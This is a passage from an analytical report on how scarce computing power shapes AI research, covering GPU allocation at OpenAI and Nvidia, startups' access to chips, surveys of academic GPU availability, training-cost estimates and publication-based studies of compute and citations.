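| Experiments | 15 | 40 | 3 | 33 |

During the day, experiments lose 80 percent of their compute. If day and night are equally long, experiments lose about a third overall. A modest surge in a product's popularity can therefore slow research a lot, and nobody outside the company would see the slowdown. Altman's warning in the spring of 2025 to expect late releases is consistent with this.

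Labs can protect research by limiting users, and OpenAI seems to have devoted most of its compute to research in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, failed or unreleased models and other research. The exact split is uncertain because the estimate relies on press reports of OpenAI's spending. However, final training runs would have to cost several times more than Epoch AI thinks to make up most of the $5 billion.

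Even with these large research budgets, researchers don't always get the computing power they ask for. *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described allocating GPUs inside the company as "pain and suffering." Companies usually don't allocate GPUs internally by price, so a manager has to choose among teams that can all argue their work is important.

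Nvidia's own researchers are also short of GPUs. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, told Goldman that his team's main complaint was that it wanted higher limits. He said that when he asks for more GPUs, Huang may answer that those are sold. An Nvidia executive has an interest in making the company's chips sound desirable, but the story is believable because Nvidia could sell each chip it keeps for more than $30,000. Nvidia could end its researchers' shortage by selling fewer chips to customers, but it is choosing revenue over research. Catanzaro said the limits had pushed his team to make its Nemotron models more efficient. He also said the team got more support once colleagues saw Nemotron as important to Nvidia's future, which suggests that chip allocation depends partly on how well a team can persuade colleagues that its project matters.

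The best-known dispute of this kind concerns safety research at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute. These sources said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though it was using far less than 20 percent.

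The sources were anonymous, and no public figures show how much compute the team received. But Leike wrote under his own name, as he left, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Neither that reply nor a longer statement Altman published with Brockman addressed the 20 percent.

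The promise was also vague. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. If the total was about the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, a fifth of it would be about 21,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate. That would have been 5 percent of the company's compute at the end of 2024 and just over 1 percent at the end of 2025. On this reading, the promise became easier to keep every year, and if the reports are right, OpenAI failed to keep it when it required the largest share of the company's compute. Scarcity alone doesn't explain that, because the company was finding chips for other projects in the same months.

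### Startups and other buyers

Companies that needed compute for their own products were limited to the capacity that the clouds' largest customers left. In January 2026 Hood said that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of these customers covered the chips' entire useful life, so by the time a startup could get those chips, they would be worn out or obsolete. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts at the time. Yet in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier labs. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the backlog includes office software as well as compute, but they suggest that labs have reserved a much larger share of Microsoft's future services than they use today.

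Jassy wrote to Amazon's shareholders in April 2026 that customers had already reserved most of the supply of some of its Trainium chips years in advance. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, told The Wall Street Journal that other companies had already claimed the power available through 2026. Kardwell benefits if customers hurry to buy, but his account matches what larger companies were telling investors.

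CoreWeave was asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts, but a young company may not know whether it will exist in three years. If it signs and its product fails, it has to find somebody to take over the chips. Otherwise, it depends on whatever capacity larger customers leave. Many startups avoid the choice by paying for a lab's model by the token, but this exposes them to the lab's limits and outages, as Retool found.

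Hospitals, banks and other regulated businesses have an added difficulty because they often need to know exactly who handles their data. In June 2026, AMD and the cloud company Rackspace agreed to install 30 megawatts of AMD hardware for such customers between late 2026 and 2028. Healthcare providers were among the first to express interest. Microsoft added more than 30 times as much capacity, about a gigawatt, in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

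It is hard to tell how common these problems are. AMD cites a survey in which 64 percent of organizations named data and infrastructure bottlenecks as their main obstacle to using AI. But AMD sells infrastructure, and that answer covers companies with disorganized data as well as those that can't get chips.

### Are most corporate GPUs idle?

*Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) argues that companies are leaving chips unused while AI startups can't get any. The 95 percent figure comes from an opinion article and means little without a definition of "idle". If it were accurate, sharing chips better might help startups sooner than building new factories would.

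Suppose a bank reserves a chip around the clock for a tool that searches its documents. Employees' requests keep the chip busy for 2.4 hours a day, at half its peak speed. The cloud company would count the chip as fully rented. Software that checks whether the chip is doing anything would show it in use 10 percent of the time. Software that measures its arithmetic would show it at 5 percent of its peak, or 95 percent "idle." No chip reaches 100 percent on the arithmetic measure, least of all in inference.

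Even if the 95 percent figure were correct, it would apply to a limited part of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, all owners other than the hyperscalers and Chinese companies, including the neoclouds and SpaceX, together held less than a quarter of it. Enterprises also rent chips from hyperscalers, and some of those must be idle too. But a few idle chips at each of a thousand companies, although they could serve many startups, are of little use to a lab that needs one connected cluster.

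A shortage can itself cause low use of chips. A company that waited six months for its chips will hesitate to give them back during a quiet spell, because it may have to wait again. Each company that keeps idle chips makes the wait longer for the others. A reliable way to get chips back on short notice might solve this, but lower prices wouldn't.

Results from Microsoft's own chips are firmer evidence that existing chips could do more. In October 2025 Nadella reported that software had produced gains of about 30 percent in serving some of OpenAI's models, on both old and new chips. In July 2026 Hood said engineers had freed more capacity on the company's existing processors and cut the time needed to get new ones running. Azure's customers bought the extra capacity within the same quarter.

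## Surveys and inventories: how much compute university researchers have

University researchers seldom sign large contracts for chips, and executives rarely discuss them on earnings calls, so evidence about their compute comes mainly from surveys of researchers and inventories of campus machines. The surveys seem to conflict. In one, researchers named talent and data as limits more often than compute. In another, more than half had been unable to run important experiments because they lacked compute.

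### Talent, data or compute

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what held their work back. It compiled a list of 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It sent three pilot versions in late spring, the main survey in June, and a small follow-up in July.

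CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Its report (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023) counts only the complete responses, so it refers to more than 400 researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a later conference paper on the same survey, includes the partial responses and refers to more than 500. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities. If CSET wrote to everybody on its lists, fewer than 2 percent replied. CSET also collected 47 responses through personal networks but left them out. Including them would not have changed the main results, according to *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's archive of the survey's methods.

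The survey asked respondents what contributed to the success of their most significant project of the past five years. Ninety percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

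Still, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute. But they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of compute. Researchers who are short of compute can often shrink an experiment, but missing data may make it impossible.

University and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. They may still have used different amounts of compute, because an hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on a data center chip. The A100, a data center chip, is more than four times as fast as the RTX 3090, a popular gaming card. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access. Academics who already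 used a lot of compute were the most worried people in the survey.

### GPUs per researcher

CSET asked how compute affected people's work, while other surveys asked how many GPUs people had. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed natural language processing researchers from July 12 to 29, 2021. They emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, and advertised the survey on Twitter. They got 312 responses, 229 of which included an estimate of how many GPUs the respondent had available. Group leaders gave the average per researcher in their group.

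Of the 229 respondents, 62 percent had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen respondents, or 6.6 percent, had more than 100 each, and together they reported 85.6 percent of the survey's 11,200 GPUs, an average of about 640 per person. The 201 respondents with the fewest GPUs reported 9.7 percent of the total, an average of between five and six per person.

The survey behind the 85.6 percent figure may have counted some GPUs twice, since two people who share a cluster of 1,000 could each report all 1,000. The total also depends on very few respondents, as a single one with 3,000 GPUs would account for more than a quarter of it. The finding that most respondents had fewer than eight GPUs is much less sensitive to either problem.

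Having few GPUs made research harder. In the year before the survey, 57.4 percent of respondents had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects. A third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results. Thirty percent had received requests from reviewers for experiments beyond their resources.

Three years later, the typical number of GPUs was no higher. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics for three weeks in April 2024 and received 50 responses from 35 institutions. It asked which GPUs they could use, how many at a time and for how long, and how much they could spend on cloud computing. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. The better-equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s.

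Two-thirds of the survey's respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Some complained of waiting up to two or three days, and longer before conference deadlines. At 41 percent of respondents' institutions, researchers couldn't connect several servers for one job, which limits the size of model they can train. Conditions varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

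The survey also found that 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. With only 50 responses, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower, even if the sample had been random. But the finding helps show that academics who wanted four H100s usually faced unequal access rather than a shortage, since anybody could rent a few in late 2024 for about $2 an hour each.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey, found similar GPU counts. It collected answers about 312 papers from 229 first authors (the numbers match those of the 2021 survey by coincidence) at 118 institutions, mostly universities. Most of their projects used one to eight GPUs, most commonly one to four.

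Hao and colleagues also collected GPU counts from published papers, where the median was four and the mean was 46. A few very large projects pull up the mean, as a few well-equipped people did in 2021. Published counts tend to be too low. For 140 papers, the researchers compared the published count with what the author told them, and 46 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than they had reported. Some had left out experiments that didn't make it into the paper. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found similar unevenness in 13,921 language-research papers from 2020 to 2025, with reported GPU power far more concentrated than citations.

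### What four GPUs can train

Many academics assume that they can't train a language model from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this for nine well-known language and vision models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using one to eight GPUs of four types. Full training runs would have taken far too long, so they estimated the training times. They found the largest batch of examples that would fit in the GPUs' memory, timed three rounds of calculation and three parameter updates, and scaled those times up to the number of rounds and updates in the original training recipe.

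One of the models was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Training it on four A100s would take 41 days with standard settings, or 18 days (72 GPU-days) with the best combination of optimizations.

Some of the optimizations have no real drawback. Software can compile the model into code that suits the chip, and programmers can replace standard routines with faster ones. Other optimizations save memory but require extra work. A GPU can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, or several GPUs can split the model's data among them instead of each storing a full copy. A machine can also move some of the data from the GPU to its ordinary memory.

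In some cases these methods reduced training time by as much as 71 percent, even though they should slow training down, because they free enough memory for larger batches, which keep the chip busier. On average the best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so it is easy to choose badly, but a few hours of testing are enough to find the best one.

The hardware cost of one training run can be estimated by spreading the price of the machine over five years, or 1,825 days:

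cost per run = price of the machine × days per run ÷ 1,825

Four A100s and a server cost about $83,500 in September 2024. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about $820 for an 18-day run. Without the optimizations, a run would take 41 days and cost about $1,880, so they save 23 days and more than $1,000 per run. Electricity adds roughly $240 to an 18-day run, at 930 watts per chip and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

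The same formula gives the cost of training Pythia-1B on other machines:

| Machine | Price | Days per run | Hardware cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,100 | 109 | $245 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $20,900 | 30 | $340 |
| 4 A100s | $83,500 | 18 | $820 |
| 2 H100s | $61,500 | 16 | $540 |
| 8 H100s | $250,500 | 4 | $550 |

The run on two gaming cards is the cheapest but also the slowest, and a student would wait more than three months to find out whether an idea worked. The two H100s are cheaper and faster than the four A100s, which a department could easily miss if it only counted GPUs.

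These costs assume the machine is busy for the full five years. If it is idle half the time, each run costs twice as much. Buying is still usually cheaper than renting for a group with steady work. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from AWS for five years cost about $650,000. Renting makes more sense for a single run. Two H100s for 16 days come to 768 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at $2 an hour.

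Research usually takes more than one run. Suppose a group wants to compare five versions of a model and train each three times, to check that the differences aren't due to chance. On four A100s, the 15 runs would take 270 days and cost about $12,400 in hardware. Time would probably be the bigger obstacle, since few academics can keep four GPUs for nine months.

Academics have good reason to want such experiments. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images and text, researchers attributed much of its success to its training method. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given the method too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that university groups are well placed to run such checks if they have the resources to train models.

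Pythia-1B is tiny by current standards, though. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take about a month to train on eight H100s, the best machine in the study. OLMo-1B, a newer model of similar size to Pythia-1B, was trained on ten times as many tokens and would take about six months on four A100s. Training Grok 4 took roughly 260,000 times as many operations as training Pythia-1B and would take around 13,000 years on the same four chips. The results show that academics can train small models for controlled comparisons, but the results are no guide to research on frontier models. Real runs would take somewhat longer than estimated because the estimates leave out some of the overhead of full training.

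### Counting the machines

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) inventoried the computers at more than 50 leading US research institutions and compared them with those of national laboratories and companies. Because it is an inventory of machines, it doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a questionnaire. It included only permanent systems with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 trillion operations a second, so it leaves out cloud credits and the small servers that many research groups own.

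It gives yearly growth rates for 2020 to 2025. If all three sectors started with 100 units of compute, three years at those rates would produce:

| Sector | Growth per year | Compute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17.8 percent | 163 |
| National laboratories | about 43 percent | 292 |
| Industry | about 78 percent | 564 |

Industry would end up with about 3.5 times as much as the universities, and the national laboratories with 1.8 times as much.

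These growth rates are only rough, because Shu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them. They report that the laboratories' top system went from 0.20 exaflops in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which is growth of 72 percent a year (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). They also write that peak speed doubled about every 18 months, which would be 59 percent a year, and neither rate matches the 43 percent figure. The industry figure looks too low for AI compute, since the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

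According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the speed of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025, while that of leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, companies would pull ahead by a factor of 2.9 over three years, which is close to the 3.5 from the inventory, although the two comparisons cover different machines. The public share of AI supercomputing fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent over the same period. The paper's dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of all such systems and probably covers public ones better than private ones, so the true public share may be even lower.

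Texas A&M was spending $45 million on a system with 760 Hopper GPUs, which Shu and colleagues expected to be one of the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

Inventories also show little about who can use a machine. About 70 percent of the top US research universities let research groups buy a share of the campus cluster in return for priority, which leaves other users with the remaining capacity. The University of Florida charged groups $260 a year per GPU, or about three cents an hour. That price is too low to limit demand, so the university has to ration by priority. A researcher can therefore be short of compute on a campus with a large cluster.

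In Germany, 55 of 64 universities had a local cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences did, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten of the country's 87 academic clusters were open only to particular research groups, and twelve generally required a peer-reviewed proposal. The analysis sorts clusters by their number of CPU cores, which is a weak indicator of their use for AI.

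### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. CSET asked people to compare compute with talent and data, while Lee and colleagues asked only whether a lack of compute had stopped important experiments. A researcher could answer yes to the second question and still need a good colleague more than extra compute. When CSET asked about compute directly, three-quarters of respondents said they had revised projects for lack of it, which fits well with the 57 percent in Lee and colleagues' survey who had been unable to run experiments.

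The surveys' dates also matter, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the 2021 language survey and the CSET survey but before the other two. In mid-2022, 59 percent of CSET's respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress in the past decade, but only 40 percent expected it to do so in the next. Many might have answered differently two years later. ChatGPT's release can't explain the contrast between the CSET survey and the language survey, though, because both came before it.

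The surveys also reached different people. CSET's respondents included many who worked on robotics or computer vision, and some of them needed far less compute than people who study large language models. The 2021 survey reached only language researchers, and the April 2024 survey spread by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. People with too few GPUs are more likely to answer a questionnaire about GPUs, so these last two surveys may overstate how common shortages are.

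"Industry" is also a broad category that includes startups and ordinary companies, whose researchers may have no more compute than a professor. In 2021, people at large companies had more GPUs than others, but a few of those people accounted for much of the difference. So the finding that academia and industry are similar doesn't mean that academics have as much compute as researchers at OpenAI.

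In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two CSET researchers explained that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much, and no longer worried about it as much as policymakers expected.

This can hide scarcity. Suppose 100 researchers want to train large models, but only 20 have the compute. Of the other 80, 60 switch to projects that need less compute and 20 keep trying. If a survey asks whether a lack of compute is holding up their current project, only 20 will say yes, although scarcity has affected the work of all 80. The survey will also miss anyone who left the field, and CSET drew its academics from lists of people who had published in leading venues.

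The surveys lend some support to this explanation. In CSET's data, the people who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. In 2021, researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet they had the least trouble running their experiments. Both patterns would also appear if some kinds of research need more compute than others. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to follow the same people over time or ask what they would have studied with more compute.

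Switching to a project that needs less compute isn't necessarily a loss. One of CSET's respondents wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things," and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. But this adaptation affects who would benefit from more compute. Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users might be the quickest to use any new supply, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. When asked what the government should provide, their respondents chose grants more often than compute, partly because they could spend grants on whatever they needed most.

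### Access in late 2026

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still uses the April 2024 survey for the number of GPUs available to academics, but it has more recent figures on spending. Median research spending at US computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50 percent between 2020 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation. In the latest year, though, the growth came from the highest-spending departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed about the same.

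Shared national computers only partly make up for this. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on them. The programs that allocate this time are now in transition. Allen and Taufer point out that applying for grants and computing time takes staff and experience, which poorer institutions often lack. The National Science Foundation also made about 20 percent fewer new grants in its 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent.

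Hardware became more expensive in the meantime. A server with eight H100s cost about $31,300 per chip in September 2024, and in 2026 sellers were asking about $40,600, although the servers may not have been identical. At those prices, a department with $1 million could have bought 31 chips in 2024 but only 24 in 2026.

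## Publication records: whether compute changes what gets studied

Researchers who change topics because they lack GPUs may stop reporting a shortage, but they usually keep publishing. Their papers show what they worked on and sometimes what hardware they used. Several groups have therefore collected thousands of papers and compared the compute used with the papers' topics, authors and citations.

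### What papers reveal about compute

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues used a language model to search 13,921 papers from three leading language-research conferences for the GPUs that the authors had used. On 400 papers that people had checked by hand, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both the type and the number right. For each paper, the researchers then calculated

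reported capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

and used the largest setup if there were several. The measure leaves out running time, so an afternoon's test on eight A100s counts as much as a month of training.

Many papers report no hardware. Only 38.5 percent of the 13,921 papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and found that published counts are also often too low. Researchers who use a company's model over the internet often have no hardware to report, because the model runs on the company's chips.

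Well-equipped groups also tend to be better known and better staffed, which could bring them citations whatever their hardware. Comparing only published papers also leaves out abandoned projects. Suppose 50 groups with plenty of compute and 50 with little each start one project. Forty of the well-equipped groups and ten of the others publish a paper, and the papers average 20 citations in both cases. Average citations would show no difference between the two, although the well-equipped groups published four times as many papers.

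### Who works on compute-heavy topics

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) examined about 650 notable models and classed as large-scale those in the top quarter of their contemporaries by training compute. Academic labs' share of large-scale models fell from around 65 percent in the early 2010s to around 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams solely from industry produced about 81 percent. The trend has continued since. Allen and Taufer report that industry made nearly 90 percent of all notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

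Besiroglu and colleagues also studied research topics, using about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. To gauge how much compute the research needed, they counted words such as "GPU," "parallelism" and "billion" in the abstracts. A 10 percent rise in such words was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of a subfield's papers that came from academic-only teams, and with a 2.76 percent fall in language modeling. The word list also includes "memory," "size" and "days," which appear in many papers that need little compute, but the researchers got similar results with other lists.

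The cause of the decline is harder to determine. When a subfield becomes commercially valuable, companies enter it and bring compute, so the academic share would fall even if professors had all the chips they wanted. The share can also fall while the number of academic papers grows, and a single company co-author removes a paper from the academic-only group.

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to isolate the effect of compute. They treated the success of deep learning on GPUs in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a natural experiment, because hardly anyone had planned for it, and linked it to greater participation in AI research by large organizations. But this success also showed companies that deep learning was worth investing in, so the study can't fully separate the effect of compute from that of commercial interest.

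*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that AI research involving companies was less varied than academic research. Company researchers specialized in compute-intensive deep learning and did less work on other methods, on ethics and on applications such as health.

Academics train few of the largest models, but they still publish many papers about large models. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that companies published the most papers on language models in the early years and that universities then gained ground, probably helped by open models. By 2024, Tsinghua, Zhejiang and two other Asian universities were among the leaders.

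Joint projects could give academics access to companies' hardware, but they are fairly rare. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that academic and industry authors write AI preprints together at a third to half the rate expected from random mixing.

### Topics at richer and poorer institutions

Universities also differ from one another. Liang and Yu, in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, compared the topics of better- and worse-resourced teams in language research from 2010 to 2022. They measured a topic's momentum with a ratio:

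topic shift ratio = share of this year's papers on the topic ÷ share of all earlier papers on it

A ratio above 1 means the topic is rising. Language models and text generation rose after 2016, while machine translation and grammatical parsing declined. Teams from the top 10 percent of institutions by estimated resources were more likely to work on the rising topics, and other teams were more likely to work on the declining ones.

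However, Liang and Yu had no data on these institutions' compute. They trained a statistical model to predict what US universities spend on computing research from their publication records, then applied it to every institution in their data. The model explained about 41 percent of the variation in spending among universities left out of its training data, and citation and publication counts contributed most to its predictions. A "low-resource" institution in this study is therefore mainly one that publishes less and gets fewer citations. Prominent departments may work on popular topics, or make topics popular, for reasons unrelated to hardware.

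The study also looked at why papers cite each other. In 2010, about a third of worse-resourced teams' citations to better-resourced teams were for a method they had used. That share fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year, four times as fast as the same share among all citations. Liang and Yu conclude that poorer teams find it increasingly hard to build on richer teams' work. The share could also have fallen because authors added more background citations as the literature grew, even if they borrowed as many methods as before. The data end in September 2022, just before ChatGPT and the spread of capable open models.

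### Acceptance and citations

If compute helps papers get accepted and cited, researchers have a reason to avoid projects for which they lack it. Hao and colleagues looked for such an advantage among papers on foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks. They identified 5,889 such papers among 34,828 accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, then added 628 rejected or withdrawn papers from one of the conferences, ICLR, for a total of 6,517. In their survey of 229 authors, the median project took four people about four months, so labor was a considerable cost too.

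The paper's abstract and the project's website, *Chasing Compute*, both link more compute to more national funding, but the abstract also links it to more citations, and the website to higher acceptance rates. The full text supports the link with citations, though only as a raw correlation, and gives little support to the link with acceptance rates. On funding, it compares countries' wealth with their number of funded papers and doesn't report a test of compute against funding.

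The evidence on acceptance is weak because ICLR was the only one of the eight conferences that published its rejected papers. The rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted papers, but Hao and colleagues describe the two distributions as "very similar." Only about one paper in six in the whole collection stated its number of GPUs. If the rejected papers did so at the same rate, the comparison would include only about 100 of them, nearly all from 2024.

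The averages are also unreliable, because the standard deviation around the accepted papers' mean of 46 GPUs was 933. If about 970 of these papers reported a GPU count, the mean has a standard error of about 30, so a difference of 20 GPUs between accepted and rejected papers could easily be due to chance.

Citations had only a modest link with the number of GPUs and a stronger one with their total speed. Some papers from groups with little compute were also highly cited. Chen and colleagues studied the same relationship with more controls:

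| | Hao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, 2022–2024 | 13,921 papers on all language topics, 2020–2025 |
| Conferences | eight | three |
| Measure of compute | number of GPUs; total speed | total speed of the largest setup |
| Adjustments in citation results | none reported | year, conference, topic, team size, number of organizations |
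| Rejected papers | ICLR only | none |

In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by reported capability had 84 to 90 percent of total capability but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. Of the papers in that top fifth, 14.5 percent were among the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1 percent of the others.

The study's main estimate covers 2,194 papers, each ranked by citations against others from the same year and topic. Ten times more computing capability was associated with a rank 3.5 percentile points higher. If a paper that used four A100s ranked in the middle, a similar paper that used 40 would rank at about the 53rd or 54th percentile. With a different database's ranking, the difference was 1.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

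The same tenfold increase was associated with 61 percent more expected citations. This looks much larger than the change in ranking, but both results can be true because a few papers get a very large number of citations. They raise the average a lot, but each moves only a few places in a ranking. Compute may therefore matter most for a paper's chance of being very highly cited. In another estimate, a tenfold increase raised the chance of reaching the top tenth by 3.8 percentage points, which is substantial when only about one paper in ten gets there. The title's claim that more compute doesn't ensure impact is right, but the advantage isn't negligible.

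Some of that advantage could come from reputation. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted for authors' earlier citations and their institutions' visibility, the estimate fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points. Differences that bibliographic records don't capture, such as access to skilled engineers, could still explain the rest.

The ranking compares papers only with others on the same topic, so it also misses any benefit compute might have in helping researchers enter a popular topic. Papers on AI agents and language modeling reported more capability than papers on syntax or sentiment analysis. The study therefore suggests that a paper on agents can do well without many GPUs, but it can't show how many groups avoided the topic because they had too few.

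### What researchers do with little compute

In Hao and colleagues' data, foundation-model papers rose from 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Most projects still used only a few GPUs, which was possible because only about 13 percent focused on training a model from scratch. Another 36 percent focused on adapting trained models and 49 percent on running them. The papers used Meta's open Llama models more than any others.

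Something similar happened after Google released its language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Many of these papers examined how the model worked internally, which took far less compute than training it. Scarcity probably explains only part of this shift. Someone who wants to understand how Llama works has no reason to train another model, even with plenty of chips. But academics who depend on released models can study only the ones companies choose to release.

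Researchers can work on efficiency with modest hardware, as some Chinese labs have shown on a larger scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in training. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and a short test can check them. The experiments for FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about two weeks on four A100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

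These figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. The requirements are also rising about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial computation will require 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same four chips more than 60 years.

A small experiment is of limited use if its result doesn't hold for larger models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that careful small runs can guide research on model design but are much less reliable for research on training data. Reviewers may ask for large experiments anyway. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine learning should give more weight to ideas, warns that such demands make research seem legitimate only when researchers have the resources to meet them. COLM, a conference on language models,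 tells its reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale compute and asks them to accept some risk that small-scale results won't hold up.

Evaluation used to be a cheaper option, but testing recent models can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees to model providers, which is about the hardware cost of training Pythia-1B on four A100s. Testing ten agents three times each would cost around $24,000, and most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running a single coding benchmark can cost thousands of dollars for some models, and that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over much of the testing.

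Specializing in topics that need less compute can be a sensible division of labor. Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*, advise academics who can't compete with the large labs, and credit their own quick promotions partly to finding a niche in AI for video games. Companies may also neglect topics that are valuable to the public. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six US universities. The universities published 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI overall, but around six times as many on medical uses and on misinformation.

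Such differences may have causes other than compute. Allen and Taufer point out that when promotion depends on grants, faculty may choose topics that are easy to fund over those they consider most important. A good test would be to give compute to randomly chosen applicants and see whether they changed topics. None of these studies had data from such a test, so they can't show how much of the specialization was a free choice.

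### Outside scrutiny of large models

The strongest argument that research is being lost concerns independent checks on companies' models. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to examine their own systems, since finding faults can improve a product, but that these reasons may be too weak. Customers and regulators find AI risks hard to judge, some harms are spread across society, and a company that tests for longer may lose its lead. Academics depend less on the product's success and are more willing to publish its flaws. To illustrate the pressure on company researchers, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, over which one author reportedly lost their job at Google.

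If academics can't build comparable models, they depend on what companies share. In a sample of NeurIPS papers, Besiroglu and colleagues found 94 that presented new models and checked whether the code was public. Academic teams released it about 81 percent of the time, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was 32 percentage points lower. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few papers, and the reported standard error is consistent with anything from about 2 to 62 points.

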